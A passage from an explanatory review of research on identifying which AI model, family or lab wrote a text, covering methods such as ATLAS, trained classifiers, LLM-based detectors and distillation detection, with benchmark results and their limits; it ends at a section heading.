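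Instead of adding up log-likelihoods, ATLAS compares the families at each token. For family *k*, it takes the ratio of *k*'s probability to each rival's, counts any ratio above 1 as exactly 1, and multiplies the results:

score of *k* = product over rivals *j* of min(p*ₖ* / p*ⱼ*, 1)^(1/T).

A family that gives the token the highest probability scores 1, and the others score less. The number T softens the penalty for giving the token a lower probability. ATLAS calculates each score with T set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, averages the four results, then averages over all the tokens and picks the family with the highest average.

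Suppose there are two families, A and B, and a text of three tokens.

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Third | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Whole text | 0.00064 (product) | 0.004 (product) | 0.75 (average) | 0.72 (average) |

B's ratio for the first token is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. With the four values of T, this becomes 0.25, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.84, which average 0.57. For the third token, A's ratio is 0.01, and the four values average 0.25. By the ordinary likelihood rule, B is more than six times as likely to have written the text, entirely because of the third token. ATLAS narrowly chooses A because A scores higher on the other two tokens. However improbable the third token is under A, A can lose at most one token's worth of score on it, an effect Ko and colleagues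 call clipping.

Clipping helps because the add-ons only approximate the families' probabilities, and one badly estimated token can outweigh dozens of good ones. If the add-ons were exact, clipping would throw away good evidence, since the ordinary rule makes the fewest errors when the probabilities are right and every candidate is equally likely beforehand. In a version of ATLAS trained on 10,000 texts per family, clipping raised accuracy on newer model versions from 78.2% to 82.8% and changed it by less than one percentage point on familiar data. Wong and colleagues found a similar gain in AI detection, where counting any token's log-likelihood below −7.5 as −7.5 raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.943.

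### MAABench: new topics and newer versions

To test ATLAS, Ko and colleagues built MAABench, which contains 228,520 texts written by four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Methods are trained only on the oldest version of each, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The newest versions include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The training texts are news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews. Patent abstracts and forum questions appear only in the tests.

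All five families received the same prompts, which gave details such as a headline or a product name and asked for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose. The prompts ruled out headings, lists and closing remarks, so methods could not rely on a model's formatting habits. For the new domains, the researchers also changed the instructions, for example by telling the model to write as a patent specialist.

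| Method | Familiar data | New domains | Newer versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 44.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| Binoculars | 45.6% | 46.5% | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| Best trained classifier | 99.6% | 95.3% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

ATLAS and the best classifiers make almost no errors on familiar data, so tests on such data barely distinguish them. ATLAS loses less than two percentage points on a new domain, which suggests that unknown topics and prompts are a manageable problem for this kind of method. It loses 15 points on new model versions, and its accuracy falls further the more recent the version is. A lab can therefore make an attribution tool less reliable by releasing its next model.

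Retraining is a partial remedy and does not need much data. With 1,000 texts per family instead of about 30,000, ATLAS still reached 98.7% on familiar data. On newer versions it reached 80.1%, which was higher than the best classifier's result with all the data. Someone with access to each new release could probably keep such a tool up to date for the major labs, although it would lag for a while after each launch.

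The errors are also uneven across model families. When both the domain and the version were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while it recognised more than 92% of Claude's own. The test contained equal numbers of texts from each family, so for every 100 texts by Claude, ATLAS wrongly attributed about 77 by Gemini or GPT to Claude. At least 43% of its attributions to Claude were therefore false.

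Ko and colleagues also ran ATLAS on OpenTuringBench, an existing collection of news articles by seven small open models. After training on news, it identified the source of 95.7% of essays, compared with 62.2% for the best competing method. When the models had revised or continued human writing, as is common in practice, its accuracy fell to 41.9%, which is well above the 14% expected from guessing but too low to support an accusation.

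### What a list of five families leaves out

These are closed-set tests, so ATLAS would have attributed a text by DeepSeek or Qwen to one of the five families. Ko and colleagues leave recognizing unlisted families to future work, although they use the scores to explore which family a distilled model most resembles. The test by Desai and colleagues is closer to the situation an investigator faces, with 34 models from 11 labs and no list of candidates to choose from.

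MAABench's "families" are also more like labs. The benchmark includes only Opus models for Claude and only Flash models for Gemini, so the results do not show whether ATLAS could tell Opus from Sonnet, or one Opus release from the next.

The collection has no texts from fine-tuned models either, although it includes two families, Llama and Mistral, whose weights anyone can download and alter. If someone fine-tuned Llama on Claude's writing, the resulting text could plausibly be attributed to either model, and MAABench has no texts for testing which one ATLAS would pick.

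## Experiments with classifiers trained on known models

Training a classifier takes only samples of each candidate model's writing, without access to the model's weights or token probabilities. Researchers send the same prompts to every candidate, label each response with the model that wrote it, and train a classifier to link features of the text to the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, software turns a text into a list of numbers, such as how many headings it has or how often "however" occurs. The classifier has one weight per number for each candidate. It multiplies the numbers by the weights, adds up the products and picks the candidate with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct model gets the highest total as often as possible. Methods that use more computation don't need people to choose which features to count. Researchers take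 an existing language model, such as Google's BERT, and train it further to output the name of the source.

The researchers then test the classifier on texts it has not seen. These texts should also answer prompts it has not seen, because a model often gives nearly the same reply when it gets the same prompt twice, and a classifier can score well just by matching near-duplicates.

### Which features give a model away

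Modarres and colleagues, whose classifiers recognised eight models from eight families 81.4% of the time, also measured what each kind of evidence contributes. They collected responses to 799 open-ended prompts and trained separate classifiers on four groups of features:

- Layout (length, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition) identified the right model 52.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.
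- Grammar and style, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the order of nouns and verbs, reached 60.7%.
- Word choice, which they measured by counting words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters, reached 80.1%, almost as much as all the groups together.
- Meaning reached 66.0%. They measured it with an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model computes for each text. Accuracy fell when they stripped out formatting and punctuation, so the embedding must also record some style.

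In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) plotted how often different models use each part of speech. The plots looked much the same for Meta's LLaMA models of every size, while those for models from the BigScience project differed markedly from one another. They then trained a simple classifier on sequences of words, characters and parts of speech. It separated essays by ChatGPT, Claude and human writers with an average F1 of 0.91. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of texts attributed to a source that really came from it with the share of that source's texts that the classifier finds.

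### Detectors that meet an unfamiliar model

An investigator rarely has samples from every model, so it matters how well a detector trained on one model works on others. In *From Text to Source*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023) had about fifty open models, ranging from 100 million to 70 billion parameters, continue web pages from their first ten words. For each model they trained a detector to tell its text from human text, then ran every detector on every other model's text. Larger models were harder to detect, especially for detectors trained on small models. Detectors trained on large models did better on other large models but worse on small ones. A model's family made no consistent difference, which the researchers attributed to the models being trained on largely the same text.

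They also trained a classifier to identify the source model. Its F1 was 0.177 over 44 labels and 0.37 over 12 families, where guessing would score about 0.02 and 0.08. It mostly confused models of the same family, especially those of neighbouring sizes. Another classifier, trained to distinguish models from copies of themselves compressed to 4 bits per parameter, was right 54.5% of the time, little better than chance. This result matters more now than it did in 2023 because so many models on Hugging Face are compressed copies. An investigator will usually have to treat a model and its compressed copies as one candidate.

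Antoun and colleagues warned against using their scores to predict real-world performance, and their attribution scores are now out of date. In the 2026 tests by Ko and colleagues, the best trained classifiers made almost no errors on texts like those they were trained on, though they had to distinguish only five model families and had far more than 800 training texts from each. Most models in the 2023 study were plain text predictors, while today's candidates are nearly all chat models, which McGovern and colleagues found easier to detect. Chat training seems to give models stronger writing habits.

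McGovern and colleagues also found that testing a detector on a new subject area caused no significant loss, but testing it on a new model made it miss many more machine texts. In the version published in 2025, they add that a detector trained on one model easily recognises others in the same family but struggles with unrelated ones. This disagrees with the 2023 finding that family made little difference, perhaps because the two teams used different collections of models.

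### One detector per model, or one per family

If a family shares a fingerprint, an investigator could build one detector for each family and cover models that nobody has sampled. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, tried both this and one detector per model, using 21 models. They turned each of the 20 open models into a detector of its own writing by adding a small trainable layer. Half of each detector's training text came from the target model, and the other half from people and the other models. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 78% to 92%, where guessing would give 50%. The best detector for each family scored between 81% for Qwen and 91% for Llama.

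To detect AI text in general, the researchers classified a text as AI-written if any of their detectors flagged it. This was right for 71% of texts with 21 detectors and 81% with six (five for families and one for GPT-4.1 nano). An existing general-purpose detector was right for 88%. The reported figures imply that the 21 detectors together flagged about 61% of human texts. That would happen even if each detector wrongly flagged only 4.4% of human texts, provided their errors were independent. False positives accumulate in the same way when an investigator checks a text against one model after another.

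*PhantomHunter* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used model families in a different way, to detect text from privately fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 11.3 million tokens of research abstracts reduced one existing detector's accuracy by 41%. But the probabilities a fine-tuned model gave to words were still closer to those of its parent than to those of other families.

The PhantomHunter detector computes the probabilities that three base models (Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral) assign to each text. A neural network uses these probabilities to estimate which model family the text belongs to. The detector then combines the outputs of three classifiers, one for each family, giving the most weight to the classifier for the likeliest family. The researchers trained it on text from the base models and from variants fine-tuned on subjects such as physics or medicine, then tested it on unseen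 variants fine-tuned on computer science or finance. Its average F1 was 0.96 to 0.97 across four settings, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for the best competing detector in each. When the researchers replaced the base models' probabilities with a classifier that used only the text, the score dropped to between 0.81 and 0.90.

These scores measure how well machine text can be told from human text, so they don't show that anyone could identify the variant or its owner. The unseen variants also came from the same three parent models as the training data. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a family's trace can survive fine-tuning, at least at the scale Shi and colleagues tested.

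### What survives rewriting

Modarres and colleagues tested how much editing their eight-family classifier could withstand, since people can edit text to hide its source. They removed obvious cues in three cumulative steps. They also had GPT-4o mini fully rewrite every response while keeping its meaning and approximate length.

| What happened to the text | Layout features | Word choice | All features |
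|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words cut | 48.8% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Headings, lists and other formatting also removed | 41.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase only | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase, then all three removals | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

An accuracy of 56% after these alterations is far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, which suggests that models differ in which points they make and in what order. However, the researchers appear to have trained the classifier on text altered in the same way as the test text, which helps its accuracy. An investigator who trained a classifier on unaltered responses and didn't know which paraphraser had been used should expect lower accuracy. In McGovern and colleagues' detection tests, a paraphrasing program called DIPPER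 lowered the F1 score of their simple classifier from 0.99 to 0.76.

Attribution is even harder with short texts. When Modarres and colleagues kept only 50 words of each paraphrased and stripped response, accuracy was about 22% for words from the beginning or middle and 27% for words from the end. It rose to about 50% for the full response, in a test limited to responses of at least 400 words. The ending was the most informative part at every length they tried, so quoting only the opening of a chatbot's answer leaves out some of the best evidence.

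### Siblings, students and light fine-tunes

That test included one model from each of the eight families. Modarres and colleagues also trained classifiers to choose between two related models, where random guessing is right half the time.

| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Same release, different size | 61% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | Same release, different size | 62% |
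| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 update | Successive versions | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Successive generations | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and distilled student | 75% |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | Teacher and distilled student | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Same release, different size | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Same lab, different product line | 83% |
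| Mistral Small, January 2025 version and 3.2 | Successive versions | 94% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and distilled student | 99.6% |

In the table, more closely related models are not consistently harder to distinguish. Two versions of Mistral Small are much easier to tell apart than two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the distilled students differ from their teachers at least as much as ordinary siblings differ from each other. Distillation does not necessarily erase the difference between student and teacher, though in these three pairs the student's developer set out to make a smaller version of the teacher.

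The score of 99.6% probably has little to do with subtle style. With all formatting, capitals and punctuation removed, layout features alone still separated the Mistral teacher from its student 98% of the time, though they then measured little except length and repetition. One of the two models probably wrote longer or more repetitive text. Full paraphrasing, which would reduce repetition, lowered the accuracy of layout features to 73%.

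Paraphrasing also makes ordinary siblings nearly indistinguishable. After a full rewrite and the removal of all surface cues, accuracy fell to between 55% and 60% on the six Llama pairs, and to 66% and 63% for the Llama and Gemma students, respectively.

Attribution is much more accurate with many texts from one source. If a classifier is right 61.4% of the time for each of the two Llama 3.1 models and errs independently from one text to the next, a majority vote over 101 texts from one model would be right about 99% of the time. The vote fails if the classifier favours one model, because it then repeats the same mistake on every text.

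The most similar models in the study were versions of a single model. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 maths problems from each of two collections, using low-rank adaptation, a small add-on to the model that ATLAS also uses. They then varied the add-on's strength in steps, from 5% to full strength. Averaged over all strengths, classifiers using a single feature group distinguished the adapted Llama from the original 58% to 60% of the time, and the adapted Qwen from the original 68% to 70% of the time. Accuracy rose with the add-on's strength. Classifiers distinguished Llama variants at neighbouring strengths only 51% to 53% of the time.

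### New tasks and new languages

Modarres and colleagues tested whether fingerprints carry over to new prompts by training on three collections of prompts and testing on a fourth. Average accuracy fell modestly, from 81.4% to 75.5%. In one collection, accuracy varied widely by type of task. It was 95% for arguments and advice, 88% for creative writing and 85% for explanations, but only 39% for texts that combined supplied notes and 36% for texts that rewrote a supplied passage.

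Rewritten text is the hardest to trace, because a model rewriting someone else's passage has little freedom in what to write and so has few chances to show its habits. Polishing drafts is one of the most common uses of chatbots, so an editor trying to find out which model polished an article faces this problem. On rewriting tasks, the classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's, which is no better than guessing.

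Knowing the prompt helps here. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all eight models' responses to a prompt, then subtracted this average from each response's embedding to isolate what set that response apart. This raised accuracy on rewriting to 49%. An investigator who knew the prompt could try something similar by sending it to every candidate model.

Changing the language between training and testing lowers accuracy far more than changing the prompt. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language were slightly more accurate in Persian (86%) and Chinese (84%) than in English. When Modarres and colleagues trained on one of the three languages and tested on another, average accuracy was 33%, and it was 20% when they trained on Persian and tested on English.

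La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, tested classifiers on news articles in 18 languages by seven models and human writers. The best classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.93 when trained on all the languages, but no more than 0.43 when trained on English alone. Training on Russian alone gave 0.68, which the researchers credit to the language's rich system of word endings. Outside their training languages, unsure classifiers tended to choose a single model, Meta's OPT after training on English and a model called Eagle after training on Russian. Such errors would wrongly attribute many texts to one developer. The classifiers also confused Llama 2 with Vicuna, a fine-tuned variant of the original Llama. All seven models are now several generations old.

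The newest multilingual test, *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses 928 books averaging about 59,000 words, written in six languages by five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and two versions of Gemini. With 10 to 30 training books per model, the best method in each language usually scored close to perfect on familiar genres, though no single method was best everywhere. A multilingual classifier trained on Italian books scored an F1 of 0.96 on familiar genres and 0.68 on new ones. It scored 0.98 on Spanish books, but classifiers trained in the other five languages averaged 0.58 on Chinese. Methods that relied on word sequences or token statistics scored close to zero in most new languages, partly because they could decline to answer, which counted as a miss. Longer texts give surer answers only if the features a classifier has learned still distinguish the models in the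 new setting.

### Program code

Reported accuracies for code are among the highest, although code might seem to leave a model even less freedom than a rewriting task. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, collected 32,000 C programs from eight models. Their best classifier, the encoder of an existing code model with a new output layer, distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy. It was 95.4% accurate when choosing among GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. In this five-way test, it recognised 723 of DeepSeek-V3's 800 programs, the lowest number for any of the five models.

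The comments models write in their code are the strongest cue. GPT-4o, for example, commented even a program that only prints one sentence, while GPT-4.1 did not. When Bisztray and colleagues deleted all comments, the accuracy of a BERT classifier on the five models fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. Deleting comments takes seconds, and they did not test deliberate disguise, such as renaming variables or having another model rewrite the program.

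The test was also easier than it looks. The 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates, such as sorting a list of a given size, so each template appeared about 13 times with different details. The researchers removed only identical programs before setting aside a fifth of the data for testing, so nearly every test program would have had similar programs from the same model in the training data. They also tried new templates through OpenAI's service and report that the classifier attributed the programs with 99% and 100% confidence. A classifier can be confident and wrong, so this is weaker evidence than accuracy over many new tasks would be.

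### Why short lists flatter a classifier

A short list tends to leave out the hardest comparisons, which are between models of the same family. Modarres and colleagues included only one model from each family in their list of eight, and Bisztray and colleagues, who had programs from three GPT models, used only one of them in the five-way test. If each of the eight families had two members as alike as the two Llama 3.1 models, a classifier that found the right family 81.4% of the time and then the right sibling 61.4% of the time would name the right model in only about half of all cases. Real families, which include fine-tuned variants, have many more than two members.

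Experiments are also more controlled than everyday use. Modarres and colleagues ran all their models at one temperature with the same settings, whereas the public uses models through apps with their own hidden instructions. The researchers note that what a classifier learns from a commercial service may reflect the service's software as well as the model. If so, the fingerprint could change when the company updates its app, even if the model stays the same.

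Most experiments use texts that one model wrote from start to finish. McGovern and colleagues think a plagiarist is more likely to start from a generated paragraph and rewrite it sentence by sentence, and they expect this to weaken their classifiers much as paraphrasing does. Greco and colleagues did not test books with several authors or deliberate attempts to hide the source, and left both to later work.

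## Tests with unlisted models and models trained on other models' output

A general-purpose chatbot, unlike a trained classifier, has no fixed list of candidates, so an investigator can show it a text and ask which model wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested this in late 2026, and their detectors' mistakes are as informative about the problem as their successes.

### Thirty-four models and no list of candidates

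Thirty-four models from 11 labs wrote 2,542 English texts, about 75 each, from the same prompts. The texts were short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The models came out between September 2024 and October 2026. Five leading models then served as detectors. Each read one text at a time, without web access or writing samples for comparison, and named the source model's developer, family and version as precisely as it could.

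| Detector | Right lab, all texts | Right lab, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right lab, other eight labs | Right family | Right version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
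| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The last two detectors were close to useless. GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 93% of the texts "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 99%, regardless of who had written them. DeepSeek's model attributed none of its own lab's texts to DeepSeek. The two Claude detectors did slightly better on OpenAI's and Google's texts than on Claude's.

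The strongest detectors stayed accurate on other languages and on models newer than themselves, two changes that made trained classifiers much less accurate. On 1,188 opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi and Polish, Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.2% of texts from the three big labs, almost the same as in English. It also named the right lab for 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, both newer than Opus 5.5. The three big labs evidently have house styles that last from one release to the next.

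Fable 5.2 named the exact version for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 never correctly identified a 2026 model. The detectors usually named an older model from the same lab instead, as one would expect if they had learned about models from text published before their own training ended.

The texts were also fairly long. The median news article had 874 words and the median story about 2,000, and only 29 of the 973 texts from the three big labs had fewer than 500. Fable 5.2 got all 29 right, but that is a small sample, and these results don't show how accurate it would be on a two-sentence social media post.

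### How much an answer of "Claude" or "GPT" is worth

The detector's answers were much stronger evidence when it named a smaller lab than when it named OpenAI or Anthropic. It was right for 300 of the 776 texts it attributed to OpenAI (39%) and 297 of the 587 it attributed to Anthropic (51%). When it named one of the eight smaller labs, it was right 79% of the time. Fable 5.2's 99.8% does not measure how far an investigator can trust these answers.

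Those figures depend on which models wrote the texts, and in this test 21 of the 34 models came from the eight other labs. Fable 5.2 attributed about 30% of those labs' texts to OpenAI. If that rate holds and the three big labs' models write 90% of the texts an investigator sees, in equal shares, about 91% of the answers naming OpenAI would be right. If the other eight labs' models write half of the texts, only about 52% would be. An investigator seldom knows the mix, and people running a covert campaign have a good reason to choose open-weight models, because the developer has no logs of their use.

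The answers are far more reliable for ruling a lab out than for identifying one. Claude had written only two of the 1,955 texts that Fable 5.2 did not attribute to Anthropic. Nobody in this test tried to disguise the writing, so the result applies only to unedited text.

### The habits that detectors cite

Each detector had to list the features behind its answer and quote examples. Desai and colleagues grouped hundreds of thousands of these observations into a profile of each lab, and the strongest three detectors described the big labs in much the same way:

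- GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence where other models would invent details, and likes aphorisms. It uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before the last item in a list.
- Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly, often by returning to the opening. It puts spaces around its dashes.
- Gemini piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and mixes curly and straight quotation marks. In news articles it invents named sources and quotations, and it gives invented people the same few common names.

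A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Opus 5.5 also did the grouping, so some of the agreement between profiles may come from how it sorts. But anyone can check a text for spaced dashes or a missing comma. These are also easy to change in seconds, so punctuation is the weakest of these clues when someone wants to hide the source.

### Inherited style or a familiar guess

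On texts from the other eight labs, Fable 5.2 recognised many older models from Moonshot and Alibaba but failed on their newest ones.

| Lab | Fable 5.2 named the right lab: earlier releases | Fable 5.2 named the right lab: newest releases | Usual wrong answer for the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, 93%; K2.6, 77% | Kimi K3, 0% | Claude |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B, 80%; Qwen3.6 27B, 89% | Qwen3.8 27B, 1%; Qwen3.8 Max, 0% | GPT |
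| Zhipu | GLM-4.7, 26%; GLM-5.1, 11% | GLM-5.3, 0% | Claude |
| MiniMax | M2.5, 7% | M3 and M3.1 Flash, 0% | GPT |
| xAI | None tested | Grok 4.7, 5% | GPT |

Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made the same mistakes. All three attributed at least 89% of the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 texts to Claude.

One explanation is distillation. If so, the detectors correctly recognised a style that two labs' models now share. The other explanation is that detectors name a famous lab when a style is unfamiliar. Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026 and K3 came out in July, so Fable could hardly have learned to associate K3's style with its name. But K3's newness can't fully explain the result, because Fable readily identified OpenAI and Google models from September and October.

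Desai and colleagues looked for signs of each. For most of the open models that detectors mistook for Claude, the explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests a fallback guess. Opus 5.5 and Argon, for instance, attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude on little evidence. But all three detectors noted Claude's dry wit in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 far more often than in earlier Kimi and GLM models, and Argon did the same for Claude's spaced dashes.

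That evidence still comes from the detectors, so the researchers also measured style without them. They used Burrows' Delta, a long-established tool for studying disputed authorship. It records how often a writer uses each of the 150 most common words, and here the researchers added 16 other features such as sentence length and punctuation. They then express each figure as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all the texts. The distance between two writers is the average gap between these figures, so writers with identical figures score 0.

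When the researchers split one model's texts into two random halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart. Except for Qwen3.8 27B, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were only 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, whereas earlier releases from the same labs were at least 0.27 from the nearest one. Kimi K3 is almost as close to a Claude model as two halves of one model's texts are to each other. The closer a model's style was to Claude relative to GPT, the more often the detectors labeled its texts "Claude", with a rank correlation of 0.85. So for these newest releases, the texts themselves resemble those of Claude or GPT models.

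The moves toward Claude and GPT could still have come from a general trend. Other researchers have found that recent models from several labs share a dense style that saves tokens, with features such as long strings of nouns. Desai and colleagues statistically removed the effect of six measures of density and recalculated the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in all three genres, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models to a GPT model. The moves toward GPT were as large as before. The moves toward Claude shrank to a median of 60% of their original size, and K3's shrank to 48%, so the shared trend may account for around half of K3's move. Six measures cannot capture every way labs might converge independently, but this is good evidence against density as the main cause.

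### ATLAS on models with known teachers

None of those labs has published a list of the models whose output it trained on, so nobody can check the distillation explanation directly. Ko and colleagues began with models whose teacher, the model that produced their training text, is known. They retrained ATLAS, their method of adapting one small model to each family's writing, on texts by GPT, Claude and Gemini only. They then collected nearly 2,000 texts from each of six public models whose makers name the teacher, and from seven widely used models whose makers don't.

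ATLAS still had to pick a family for every text, but the researchers also counted a text as rejected if none of the three adapted versions predicted it better than the original model did.

| Model | Stated teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B student | GPT | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B student | GPT | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B student | Claude | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
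| Qwen3.5 4B student | Claude | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 30B student | Gemini | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 8B student | Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | None | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
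| MiniMax M2.7 Turbo | None | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | None | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Falcon3 7B | None | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | None | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

ATLAS found the right teacher for all six students. The two GPT students started from different base models, Qwen and Llama, so ATLAS was detecting the teacher's influence and not just the base model's. This is direct evidence that distillation transfers a recognisable style. That style also misleads someone tracing a single text, because 93% of the texts by the larger Claude student would be attributed to Claude.

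The results for the seven widely used models are harder to interpret. ATLAS rejected almost none of their texts, but it rejected 30% of those by a student model that had learned from GPT. Falcon3 and Granite, the two comparison models with high rejection rates, are also older, and Falcon3 dates from December 2024. A low rejection rate may therefore show that a model writes like a current chatbot, whether or not its developer used another lab's output. Five further models, including Grok 4.7, were also closest to GPT. Because there were only three possible answers, some of them may have matched GPT only because the other two fit worse.

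ATLAS, which could not name Moonshot as a source, attributed 85% of its texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude. Fable 5.2, which could name any lab, attributed 77% of the K2.6 texts it was given to Moonshot. The two results are compatible, because K2.6 writes more like Claude than like GPT or Gemini but also has a distinct style that a better-informed detector can recognise.

### Looking for the teacher of a whole model

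Someone who suspects that a model is a copy can collect hundreds of its texts, which is much more useful than having only one. Two 2026 studies use such collections to look for the teacher, the model whose output the suspected copy was trained on, but their methods have different requirements.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version, or checkpoint, of the same model. They send the same prompts to several possible teachers, measure the log-likelihood the suspect assigns to each teacher's answers, and subtract the log-likelihood the checkpoint assigned to them. Suppose the suspect averages −1.4 per token on teacher A's answers and −0.9 on teacher B's, while the checkpoint averaged −1.9 and −1.0. A is the likelier teacher because the suspect gained 0.5 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, which were already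 easy for the checkpoint to predict.

The researchers distilled small models themselves and kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, while using only the suspect model's probabilities identified it for two. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven real-world models known to have been trained on its output. Training on 32 examples was enough to leave a detectable trace.

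Naming the best of several candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. To decide whether one was, the researchers required the winner to lead by a set margin on two sets of prompts. This detected 13 of the 19 students, but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama 3.3. When they set the margin without examples from the teacher in question and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the method failed completely when only R1's final answers were available. Developers of closed reasoning models often show users only a summary of the working, or none of it.

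An outsider may have no earlier checkpoint and no access to probabilities. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that uses only text the suspect and candidate models generate now. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech. For example, "Let me try" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, a pattern that one Qwen model uses often and that models trained on its output pick up. SCOUT discards patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. It then checks whether the suspect is closer to one candidate than expected from the distances between the candidates.

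When students were tested straight after distillation, SCOUT detected 18 of 19 trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates, it attributed no student to any remaining model. A harder test used 12 public models that various developers had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT attributed all 12 to R1 on all four sets of prompts. The checkpoint method also attributed all 12 on mathematics prompts, but only 0 and 4 on the two conversation sets. Its mathematics result fell to 3 when the "earlier" checkpoint had already been trained on R1's output.

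SCOUT's perfect score deserves some caution because all 12 models share one teacher and the test did not let SCOUT abstain. The result also depends on how many shared patterns SCOUT discards. On one conversation set, it was right for all 12 models when it discarded 10% or 15% of the patterns, but for only one when it discarded none or 25%. An investigator working on a new case would have no known answers to use in choosing that percentage.

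Closely related models are hard to tell apart here too. Jang and colleagues report that adding sibling models to the candidates "sharply reduces" exact attribution from current outputs, because successive releases, or models linked by distillation, can write too similarly. The ten candidates in Rawat and colleagues' real-world test included only one DeepSeek model, so the test didn't show whether their method could distinguish R1 from a sibling. A finding that a student model learned from some Claude model is therefore more reliable than a finding that it learned from Opus 4.8 specifically.

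### What a resemblance proves about distillation

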